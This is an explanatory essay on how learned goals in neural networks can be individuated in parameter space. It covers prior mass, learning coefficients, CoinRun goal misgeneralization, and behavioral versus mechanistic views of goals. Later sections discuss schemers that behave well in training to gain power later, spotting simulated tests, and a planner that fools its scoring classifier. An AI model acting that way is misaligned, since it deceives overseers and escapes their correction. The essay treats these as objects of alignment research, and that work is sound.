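# Behavioral and mechanistic ways of individuating learned goals in parameter space

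## Goals, parameters and volume in parameter space

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some arguments in the field predict which goal a neural network will learn by comparing how many settings of its parameters, the internal numbers its behavior depends on, would produce each goal. Some settings would give the network the intended goal. Others would give it a proxy goal, which earns equally good scores in training but can lead to different actions elsewhere. If far more settings produce a proxy goal, the argument goes, training will probably end at one of them.

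Such a comparison needs a rule for when two parameter settings have the same goal, which philosophers call a criterion of individuation. Behavioral individuation counts two settings as having the same goal if they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. Mechanistic individuation instead counts them as the same if the same kind of internal computation produces their outputs. Two networks can match under one rule and differ under the other, so the choice of rule changes the sets being compared and may change the result.

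### Parameters, training loss and ties

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of one frame of a video game. The network combines these with its parameters in a series of layers to produce an output, such as a probability for each button on the controller. Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of the parameters. Each setting is a point in this space, which has d dimensions for a network with d parameters.

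Training is a search through this space. Developers choose a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training examples. They then run gradient descent, which starts from a random point and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step. In reinforcement learning, where a network acts in an environment and collects rewards, the shortfall from the best achievable reward (the regret) serves as the loss.

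Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the parameter-function map M, which sends each parameter setting θ to the input-output function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings can map to one function. For example, a ReLU neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Every ReLU network has this freedom at every parameter setting. Other freedoms exist only at some settings, and these will matter more. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, which allows its incoming weights to take any values without changing the function.

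Parameter settings that compute the same function must have the same loss. Settings that compute different functions can also have the same loss, as long as the functions agree on the training data. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n data points of d numbers each. By that formula, 2,784 parameters are enough to memorize arbitrary labels for 1,000 images of 784 pixels. Working networks are far larger, so they can fit their training data in a huge number of ways that disagree on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification in *You Are What You Eat*, and trace the disagreements to differences in the algorithms the networks have learned.

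### The agent and the coin

Different goals can earn the same score in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. On those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same actions and earn the same score. *CoinRun* (2023) notes that a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right end are the same reward function on the training levels.

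Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers also worked out how often agents would miss an invisible coin, which they could hit only by accident. The agents missed the real coin slightly less often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

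More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere. But a developer can separate two goals this way only after noticing that both fit the training data. Even in CoinRun, another candidate goal was to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favor "go right" over it. In a richer task, nobody could list all the candidates.

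When two goals have equal loss, the loss cannot explain why training ends at one of them. The explanation must be inductive bias, meaning everything about the network's design, starting point and training procedure that makes some of the tied solutions more likely than others. Langosco and colleagues concluded that goal misgeneralization, their name for the CoinRun failure, depends mostly on these biases. Alignment researchers appeal to inductive bias for the same reason, most contentiously in counting arguments about schemers, which are models that perform well in training as a means to some other long-term goal.

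The bias is hard to predict from first principles even in a simple setting. Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension, lets the coin's position vary in a fraction ε of training episodes, and asks how likely a trained two-layer network is to follow the proxy when the two policies differ. For linear policies, the answer provably depends on how the input encodes the scene, not on the random initialization. For networks of finite width, Levine listed the problem in September 2026 as open for every ε, including zero, even at width two.

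### Simplicity as prior mass

People often express the inductive bias of neural networks by saying that training favors simple solutions. "Simple" could mean many things. "Go right" takes fewer words than "go to wherever the coin is", but nothing guarantees that a short English description matches what is simple for a network. Prior mass offers a definition that one can measure. Draw a network's parameters at random from the distribution that sets its starting point, before any training. The prior mass of a set of parameters is the probability that the draw lands in the set. For a single function f, the set in question contains every setting that computes f:

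P(f) = probability that a random θ satisfies M(θ) = f

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated these probabilities for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers sampled up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, though even one repeat would be unlikely if all functions had equal mass. The frequencies followed a curve on which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r · ln 2^128), or about 1 in 89 for the most common one. The researchers estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

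The functions with high probability all had short descriptions, as judged by a standard compression method. Changing the distribution of the random draws had very little effect. Theory had predicted a ceiling of this shape:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, while a and b depend on the network and not on f. The upper bound falls exponentially as K(f) grows, so a complex function cannot have a large prior mass, though a simple function may have a small one. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) acknowledges that the bound implies any bias will be toward simplicity but does not explain why networks are biased at all.

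If we trained agents by the crudest possible method, drawing parameters at random until a draw fits the training data, prior mass would predict how often we got one goal rather than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one draw in a million gives an agent that fits the data by going right, and one in a hundred million gives an agent that fits by seeking the coin. This method would then produce a right-going agent about 100 times as often as a coin-seeking one, because the training data rules out every other kind of agent without changing the ratio between these two.

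### How volume depends on degeneracy

With yes-or-no outputs, the parameter settings that compute a given function can fill a solid region. When a loss varies smoothly, the settings that exactly minimize it usually form a thinner set, such as a point or a curve, which has no volume. We can instead measure V(c), the volume of the settings whose loss is within a tolerance c of the minimum. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe this as asking how many parameters are almost as good as the best one.

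Two tiny networks, each with two parameters x and y, show what V(c) depends on. The task for both is to always output zero. Network A takes two independent inputs, u and v, each with mean zero and variance one, and outputs x·u + y·v. Its mean squared error is x² + y². Network B takes only u and multiplies it by two weights in sequence, giving y·x·u. Its mean squared error is x²y². In both networks, x and y range from −1 to 1, so the parameter space is a square of area 4.

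Network A gets the task exactly right at a single point, x = y = 0. The settings with loss at most c form a disc of radius √c, so

V(c) = πc

Network B gets it exactly right whenever either weight is zero, that is, on the whole cross made up of the two axes. The settings with loss at most c are those where |xy| ≤ √c. In one quarter of the square, the strip with x below √c counts in full and contributes an area of √c. For larger x the condition is y ≤ √c/x, and integrating this from √c to 1 gives √c · ½ ln(1/c). Adding up the four quarters,

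V(c) = 4√c · (1 + ½ ln(1/c))

| Tolerance c | Area for loss x² + y² | Area for loss x²y² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 | about 10,000 |

Both networks have two parameters, and both can do the task perfectly. Network B has a far larger volume of settings that nearly do it, and the ratio of its volume to the other network's grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. This is because network B is degenerate, meaning that from any of its perfect settings one can move in some direction without changing the function.

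The same pattern holds in general. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, worked it out in singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameters can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the result to the neighborhood of a single minimum. As c shrinks,

V(c) ≈ k · c^λ · (ln(1/c))^(m−1)

where k is a constant. Leaving out the slowly varying logarithm gives the short form V(c) ~ c^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. For Network A, λ = 1 and m = 1. For Network B, measured at the crossing of the axes, λ = ½ and m = 2. A minimum with no degeneracy in d dimensions looks like a bowl, and its near-optimal settings form a ball or ellipsoid whose volume grows as c^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Degeneracy can only bring λ below that. Daniel Murfet,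 a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave a shortcut for easy cases when interviewed by Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*: if the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. With ten parameters and only eight squares, λ is 4 instead of 5.

Lau and colleagues also explain why a solution with low λ counts as "simple". Specifying a parameter setting to within a small tolerance takes some number of bits, and halving the tolerance takes roughly λ more. A solution with low λ therefore needs less precision in its parameters.

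### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning starts with a prior distribution over parameters and reweights every setting by how probable it makes the data. The reweighted distribution is the posterior. Unlike gradient descent, this process does not follow a path through parameter space. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has its prior weight multiplied by e^(−nL), where the loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to the total weight in it. Researchers usually work with the free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of that total, so a region with lower F has a larger share.

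The volume law leads to a formula for F by a rough argument. A setting whose loss exceeds the regional minimum L by an amount c carries e^(−nc) times the weight of the best setting. That factor stays near 1 while c is below 1/n and soon becomes negligible above it. The total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which is roughly n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n

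Watanabe's theorem makes this rigorous, with smaller correction terms. The term nL penalizes a poor fit to the data and grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the term λ log n penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. A region can therefore make up for a somewhat worse fit by being more degenerate, but only while n is modest.

In the coin example, suppose the "go right" and "get the coin" solutions each occupy one region, and the coin-seeking region's λ is higher by Δλ. Both regions have the same loss on the original levels, so the nL terms cancel and the posterior odds in favor of "go right" are about n^Δλ. With Δλ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the odds are about 10,000 to 1, and more data of the same kind increases them. Nobody has derived which region actually has the lower λ. Langosco and colleagues observed only that going right appeared easier to learn.

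If the coin is elsewhere in a few levels, going right has an extra average loss of δ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues analyze the general form of this case, comparing a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one. The simple solution has the larger posterior share until n/log n reaches Δλ/δ, after which the complex one does. With Δλ = 5, the switch comes at about 4,200 examples if δ = 0.01 and about 54,500 if δ = 0.001. This is directionally consistent with the large effect of randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels, although this version of the formula covers prediction, not reward.

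Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended it to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. They tested its predictions in a task much like the coin game. A mouse on an 11-by-11 grid has to reach a cheese that lies in the top-left corner more often than chance would predict. In the run they illustrate, the agent first moved up or left at random wherever the cheese was, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change the regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose, as one would expect if training gave up simplicity for accuracy in steps.

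### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

The free energy formula describes Bayesian posteriors. Applying it to gradient descent is an assumption, because gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and does not average over parameter space. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assumed that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. Murfet called the inference from Bayesian stages to stages of training "not a theoretically justified step", one that researchers have to check by experiment. Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relation between their posterior and SGD open.

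Some results support the assumption. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to find degenerate solutions, but shows that a version of gradient descent with added random noise drifts toward the more degenerate parts of the set of minima, and that this pull grows very strong near them. Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy. Training did reach simpler solutions with these choices, but this supports the assumption only in part. How simple the solutions were depended on the optimizer settings, which a volume computed from the loss alone leaves out.

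The most direct test compares gradient descent with drawing networks at random from those that fit the training data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a sampling method from statistical physics to find the typical test accuracy of networks that fit the training data perfectly, and compared it with gradient descent's. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each restricted to two values. For their base model and a standard set of handwritten digits, the typical network that fit 30 training images scored 28.5% on new images, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 training images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. For every model and dataset tested, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, though not always smaller than at 300.

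With little data, gradient descent ended in places that were far from typical by volume. This mismatch gets worse with size in one theoretical setting, matrix factorization, which is a common simplified model of a neural network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random drawing in this setting generalizes worse as the network gets wider and is inferior to gradient descent. Volume looks like a useful but unreliable guide to what training finds. Pakman and colleagues also tested on new images of the same kind as the training images, whereas the coin problem concerns levels unlike any in training. Their figures therefore do not settle how well volume predicts which of two tied goals an agent ends up with.

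### Volume of which set?

The coin calculation above assumes that each goal has one region and one λ, which would be a simplification even if gradient descent sampled exactly like a Bayesian posterior. The local learning coefficient describes the neighborhood of a particular parameter setting, but the goal "go right" does not specify a single neighborhood. One agent might go right because it presses the same button whatever the screen shows, while another might find the far wall and steer toward it. Their settings could lie far apart in parameter space, so measuring the volume of "go right" requires deciding whether to add the two volumes together.

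Deciding which agents belong to the "go right" set can change how the set's volume scales as well as its total volume. Furman and Lau note that the learning coefficient of a whole space is the smallest of the local coefficients at its lowest-loss points. In their example, the loss x²y⁴, the loss grows as the square of distance from the line x = 0, where λ is ½, and as the fourth power of distance from the line y = 0, where λ is ¼. The whole space therefore has λ = ¼. Similarly, including one very degenerate group of agents in the "go right" set lowers the exponent of the entire set, and with enough data the exponent outweighs every other difference in volume. Pakman and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with the claim that networks that generalize well take up most of the volume. Whether a network generalizes well depends on the test used, so the training data alone do not define the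 set.

Measuring the volume of the parameters with goal G requires first deciding which parameters belong to that set. The training loss cannot determine this, because the rival goals achieve the same loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby parameters whose outputs stay close to those of a given network, but that choice already favors defining the set by similar outputs.

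## The case for identifying a goal with behavior

On the behavioral view, the "go right" set contains every parameter setting that makes the agent go right, however the network produces the movement. Membership in this set is much easier to check than membership in a set defined by mechanism, because anyone can run an agent and see what it does, whereas finding out which computation produces its actions means reverse-engineering the network. The behavioral view also fits the concerns of alignment researchers, because the harms they worry about are behaviors. An AI that seizes power does the same damage whether it got there by careful planning or by a collection of habits.

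Shimi, an alignment researcher, argues in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* that people who discuss goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviors. They worry, for instance, that a goal-directed system would adopt subgoals useful for almost any final goal, and would therefore resist correction. Shimi adds that even a purely structural definition of goal-directedness would constrain how the system behaves. On this view, a network's internal structure can be good evidence of what it will do, but it does not define the goal.

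### Goal realism and goal reductionism

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) defends a strong version of the behavioral view as part of an attack on counting arguments. It contrasts goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope favor, with goal realism. Goal realism holds that an agent's goal is fundamental and explains its behavior. In one realist picture, the agent has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine" that will pursue whatever the slot contains. Goal reductionism holds that talk of goals is a way of categorizing patterns of behavior. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may describe the result as pursuing a goal if that sums up the behavior compactly.

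Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a goal slot. An engine that could serve any goal would have to store information irrelevant to its current goal, and it could not use shortcuts that work only for that goal. A network trained for one task should therefore end up more specialized.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a network with an explicit internal objective might not behave as if it were pursuing that objective. In their example, a system plans a hospital's operations by sampling N plans from a language model, scoring each with a classifier that estimates the odds of a malpractice lawsuit, and picking the plan with the lowest score. From its internals, we might say that the system's goal is to minimize lawsuits. But if N is 1, the classifier has no influence and the system does whatever the language model suggests. If N is enormous, they expect the system to find plans that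 fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They do not expect it to blackmail administrators into canceling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary hospital plans would lead it to give such a scheme an extreme score.

This is a thought experiment, but it shows that calling a component an "objective" does not determine what the whole system will pursue. It gives less support to the idea that we can ignore the internals, because Belrose and Pope predict the endless cleaning by reasoning about how the classifier works rather than by watching the system.

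Another of their examples comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at small black dots in the air, most of which are flies, could be aiming at flies or at black dots. Both aims lead to the same snaps and the same meals, so natural selection cannot favor one over the other. Fodor considered this a flaw in the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who replied that Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has an inner goal with a precise content. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Belrose and Pope think the same is true of training, and that this makes alignment easier than it would be if developers had to select for the right inner content.

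A frog that cannot tell flies from other black dots will snap at both wherever we put it. "Flies" and "dots" may therefore describe the same behavior everywhere, and a reductionist can say that the question about the frog has no answer. The coin agents raise a similar question, but it has an answer, because "get the coin" and "go right" describe the same behavior while the coin is at the right end and different behavior once it moves.

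### The intentional stance

Belrose and Pope cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett in support of their view. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy for predicting behavior called the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

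On this view, attributing a goal to a system must help us predict behavior that we couldn't already predict. Dennett excludes a lectern for this reason. We could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there, but we already knew that it would do nothing, so the supposition adds no predictive power. By the same test, we can correctly predict where Langosco and colleagues' agents go when the coin moves if we suppose that they want to reach the right end of the level, but not if we suppose that they want the coin.

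Dennett also gives a reason to classify systems by what they do rather than how they are built. Suppose Martians with perfect physics could predict the stock market particle by particle. When a broker ordered 500 shares of General Motors, they would foresee every finger movement and vocal cord vibration. But they would miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Different parameter settings can likewise produce the same behavior, and a classification by internal computation might put them in different groups.

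The thermostat also suggests that a system's internals alone may not determine what its goal is about. The same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different sensors and outputs, so nothing inside the mechanism makes its goal a temperature.

Belrose and Pope write that people "may or may not decide to interpret" an AI as having a goal. Dennett is more of a realist. He agrees that adopting the intentional stance is a choice, but insists that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Two rival interpretations can succeed equally well, and then there is no further fact about which one is right. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more skeptical. They find problems both with inferring goals from behavior and with probing for them in a model's internal states, and conclude that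 nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Same behavior on which inputs?

To use the behavioral view in parameter space, we need to say which inputs count. If D is the set of those inputs, the rule for when two parameter settings are equivalent is

θ₁ ~_D θ₂ if and only if f_θ₁(x) = f_θ₂(x) for every x in D

For an agent that chooses its actions partly at random, the output is the probability of each action. Having the same outputs on every input in D is an equivalence relation, so it divides parameter space into non-overlapping classes. Adding inputs to D can split a class but never merge two.

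The three natural choices for D are the training inputs, the inputs that developers expect in deployment, and all possible inputs. A simplified coin game shows how they differ. The agent starts in the middle of a level and can go left or right. The coin is always on the right in training but can be on either side in deployment. Some possible levels take place at night, though developers don't expect the agent to encounter one.

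| Agent | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Coin on the left, at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | right | left | left |
| Goes right | right | right | right |
| Seeks the coin except at night | right | left | right |

If D contains only the training inputs, all three agents are in the same class. This version of the view cannot distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, so it removes the question of which goal training produces instead of answering it. The classes are also very large. Valle Pérez and colleagues' small network has seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 combinations. If the training data cover 100 of these, each class can contain up to 2^28 functions (about 268 million), which differ only on the other 28 combinations.

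On expected deployment inputs, the agent that goes right behaves differently from the other two. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses a definition of this type. A model's behavior in a setting is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing that task well. The model need not represent the goal internally. A "train goal" is consistent with behavior in training and a "test goal" with behavior in testing, and there can be several of each. In the original coin experiments, getting the coin and going right were both train goals, but only going right was a test goal.

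Under this definition, a behavioral test has to compare what agents do, not just how well they score. *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the right end collected it in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that switched randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving right while crouching or dropping down collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from dodging monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin, and it sometimes ended up jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

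Behavior in deployment can also fall between two goals. In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and was tested on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but its behavior lay between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. Assigning it one goal or the other would require an arbitrary cutoff.

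A deployment set also depends on a forecast of how the agent will be used. If users begin running the agent on night levels, the first and third agents in the table move into different classes, although neither network has changed. Using all possible inputs avoids this, and each class then contains exactly the parameter settings that compute one function. But nobody can check every input, since there are about 10^1888 possible images of 784 pixels with 256 shades of gray per pixel. The classes also become too narrow to match what people mean by a goal. Two coin-seeking agents that differ only in how they respond to a screen of random static would count as having different goals.

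Belrose and Pope use three versions of this view. They say that reductionism turns questions about goals into questions about behavior "observable in the training data". When discussing the frog, they say it is enough for a system to behave well in the scenarios it is likely to encounter. In a footnote, they argue that an agent's goal cannot change without its behavior changing in some possible scenario, since a difference that never showed up in behavior would have no practical consequences. The footnote's claim is the hardest to deny, but nobody can test every possible input. The training version is easy to test but does not settle the coin question. The version about likely scenarios is the most useful for predicting harm, provided those scenarios are forecast correctly.

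### From behavior to goals

We cannot determine an agent's goal even from a perfect description of its behavior. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually describe a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Many reward functions can lead to the same behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones do. It groups reward functions that lead to the same result, such as the same policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions).

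One way to change a reward function without changing the best policy is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount rate, says how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Suppose that an agent has to go from a start square to a middle square and then to a coin worth 10, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 at the middle square and 0 elsewhere. The new reward pays 4.5 for reaching the middle, 5 for going on to the coin, and −5 for turning back. It looks as if the agent now values the middle square for its own sake. Yet the direct route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the old reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the new one. The totals also match for every detour, because the added terms cancel along the way. Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so a reductionist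 can reasonably say that the two reward functions describe one goal.

Other changes matter more, such as a change in how often an action succeeds. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, while another gives 0 for success and 10 for failure. The action's average reward is 5 under both, so they lead to the same behavior. If the success rate rises to 90%, the average becomes 9 under the first and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved a general form of this: wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one, reward functions that were indistinguishable before can give an action any average reward. The result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. An agent that learned about the change and replanned could therefore reveal a difference that was not visible in its earlier behavior.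 To detect this, D would have to include inputs from environments where actions have different effects.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that observing an agent in more environments cannot remove. The paper splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. If we know nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any policy. An agent that goes right might want to go right and be good at it. It might want to go left and always choose the worst action for getting there. Or it might want nothing and go right regardless. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest, and reversing both the planner and the reward adds little complexity.

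Anyone who infers goals from behavior therefore has to assume something about how competent the agent is. Langosco and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They compare how probable an agent's path through a level is under different reward functions, and then update a prior over those functions:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) · P(R)

A common choice makes P(path | R) proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Suppose an agent runs past the coin to the end of a level, and each candidate goal gives a reward of 10 for success. If the constants of proportionality are equal, this run favors "go right" over "get the coin" by e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. On a training level, where the same run achieves both goals, the ratio is 1 and the prior odds don't change.

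Sorting systems by behavior does not yet sort them by goal, because the same behavior can fit many reward functions, and systems with the same goal can behave differently. For example, a clumsy agent and a skilled one take different paths to the same coin. A reductionist therefore also needs a rule for which behaviors count as pursuing a goal, and that rule will include assumptions that cannot be derived from the behavior.

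### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block gives a famous argument against judging minds by behavior alone. He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next sentence from it. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

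Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. A machine that looks up its responses in a table could talk and act exactly like someone determined to get a coin, yet it seems odd to say that the table wants anything. Psychologism denies intelligence only to beings that produce their behavior in certain ways, and Block accepts that Martians with a psychology very different from ours could be intelligent.

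The best reply is that such a table would be far too large to be one of the networks under comparison. By Block's own rough estimate, an hour-long conversation would require about 10^1500 entries, while the largest networks have around 10^12 parameters. Dennett argues that as a system handles more inputs and kinds of action, a design that treats each case separately soon becomes impossibly large, so the system must use a compact, general way of representing the world. If he is right, matching behavior over a wide enough range of inputs would limit how different two networks could be inside.

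Block anticipated a version of this reply. He says that if we define intelligence as sensible behavior without an explosion in computing resources, we have added a condition on internal processing and conceded his point. This objection works against a definition of intelligence, but less well against a comparison of parameter settings. The size of the network that developers chose to train already limits the computing resources, so the definition of a goal does not need to mention that limit.

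The reply depends on the input set D. A network cannot store every conversation, but by the formula Levine cites, it can easily memorize its training data. If D contains only the training inputs, a network that works like Block's table and one that has learned a general rule can both exist, and they are in the same class. Block also suggests that a machine with a smaller table and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, so limited size does not rule out every shallow imitation.

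### Does the view revive behaviorism?

Critics of goal reductionism object that it repeats the mistakes of behaviorism, the program of explaining minds through behavior and dispositions to behave, which psychologists and philosophers largely abandoned. One of the standard arguments against behaviorism that Block reviews, from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that a desire leads to particular behavior only in combination with other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will reach for one only if they know what it is. Similarly, an agent that wanted the coin but was convinced that coins are always at the right end would act just like one that wanted to go right. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a mathematical version of the same point.

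Another argument compares schemers to perfect actors. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and we can also imagine people who feel none but pretend perfectly. A schemer pretends too, behaving well in training for the sake of some other goal. If D contains only training inputs, a successful schemer belongs to the same class as an honest model on the behavioral view.

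Reductionists can answer that a schemer, unlike Putnam's perfect actors, is dangerous only because it would eventually act differently. A large enough set of inputs would include one where it does, which would distinguish it from the honest model. A model that kept up the act on every possible input would never do any harm. They can also point out that training works directly on behavior. Belrose and Pope describe a common reinforcement learning algorithm as a generalized form of imitation, in which the network learns to copy its more successful runs and avoid less successful ones. Behaviorists had no comparable equation for how the humans they studied learned.

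The first answer is stronger. The second explains how training changes a network's actions on the training inputs, but the dispute is about what the network does on other inputs. Each update changes parameters that many inputs share, so its effects on those other inputs depend on how the network is organized internally.

A difference with no effect on behavior can still have practical consequences, because networks that give the same output for every input can respond differently to further training. The earlier network, which multiplies its input u by two weights, x and y, is an example. It outputs zero for every input both at x = 0, y = 0 and at x = 1, y = 0. If we then train it to output u, the loss is (xy − 1)². At the first setting, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. At the second, increasing y lowers the loss, and the network learns the new task.

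A reductionist could count behavior after retraining as behavior in a possible scenario. *Goal Misgeneralization* similarly treats a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it perform well. But a criterion that includes retraining no longer depends only on the function f_θ, and it can put two parameter settings that compute the same function into different classes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) moves further from the purely behavioral view and proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

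## The case for identifying a goal with an internal mechanism

An honest model and a successful schemer behave alike in training, but on the mechanistic view they have different goals because they behave that way for different reasons. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, calls schemers deceptively aligned and defines them by their reason for looking aligned. In an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. A candidate who wants the business for their own purposes will try to make the same impression as one who wants to help.

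Adding training inputs may not separate the two models. Developers could move the coin around until every agent that only goes right has failed. Hubinger assumes they do this so thoroughly that any model with a perfect score must understand exactly what they want. But a schemer also understands what they want, and does it for as long as that serves its own purposes. Hubinger's definition of training includes everything up to the point where the model could do something catastrophic that its developers couldn't correct in time. The two models may therefore differ only on inputs after that point, when testing them could lead to a catastrophe.

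The reductionist reply was that some possible input would expose the schemer, but that input may be a real opportunity to seize power. Nobody should supply one as a test, and a capable schemer might recognize a simulated one. The mechanism that makes the model a schemer is already in the network during training, and developers could in principle find it then. Hubinger tries to answer the separate question of which kind of model training favors by comparing classes of models that all score perfectly.

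### Two programs with the same output

Computer scientists call two programs extensionally the same if they give the same output for every input, and intensionally the same if they also follow the same procedure. ("Intensional" is unrelated to "intentional.") Behavioral individuation is an extensional rule, applied to the inputs in D, while mechanistic individuation is an intensional one.

*Behavior versus structure*, an introduction to the distinction for AI, gives the example of two sorting programs, bubblesort and quicksort. Bubblesort goes through a list comparing each item with the next, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until the list is sorted. Quicksort picks one item, moves everything smaller in front of it and everything larger behind it, and then does the same within each part. Both turn 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. But if we interrupt them after one round, bubblesort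 has produced 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, while quicksort, starting from the 4, has produced 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. For 1,000 items in random order, quicksort also makes far fewer comparisons, about 11,000 on average against nearly 500,000 for bubblesort.

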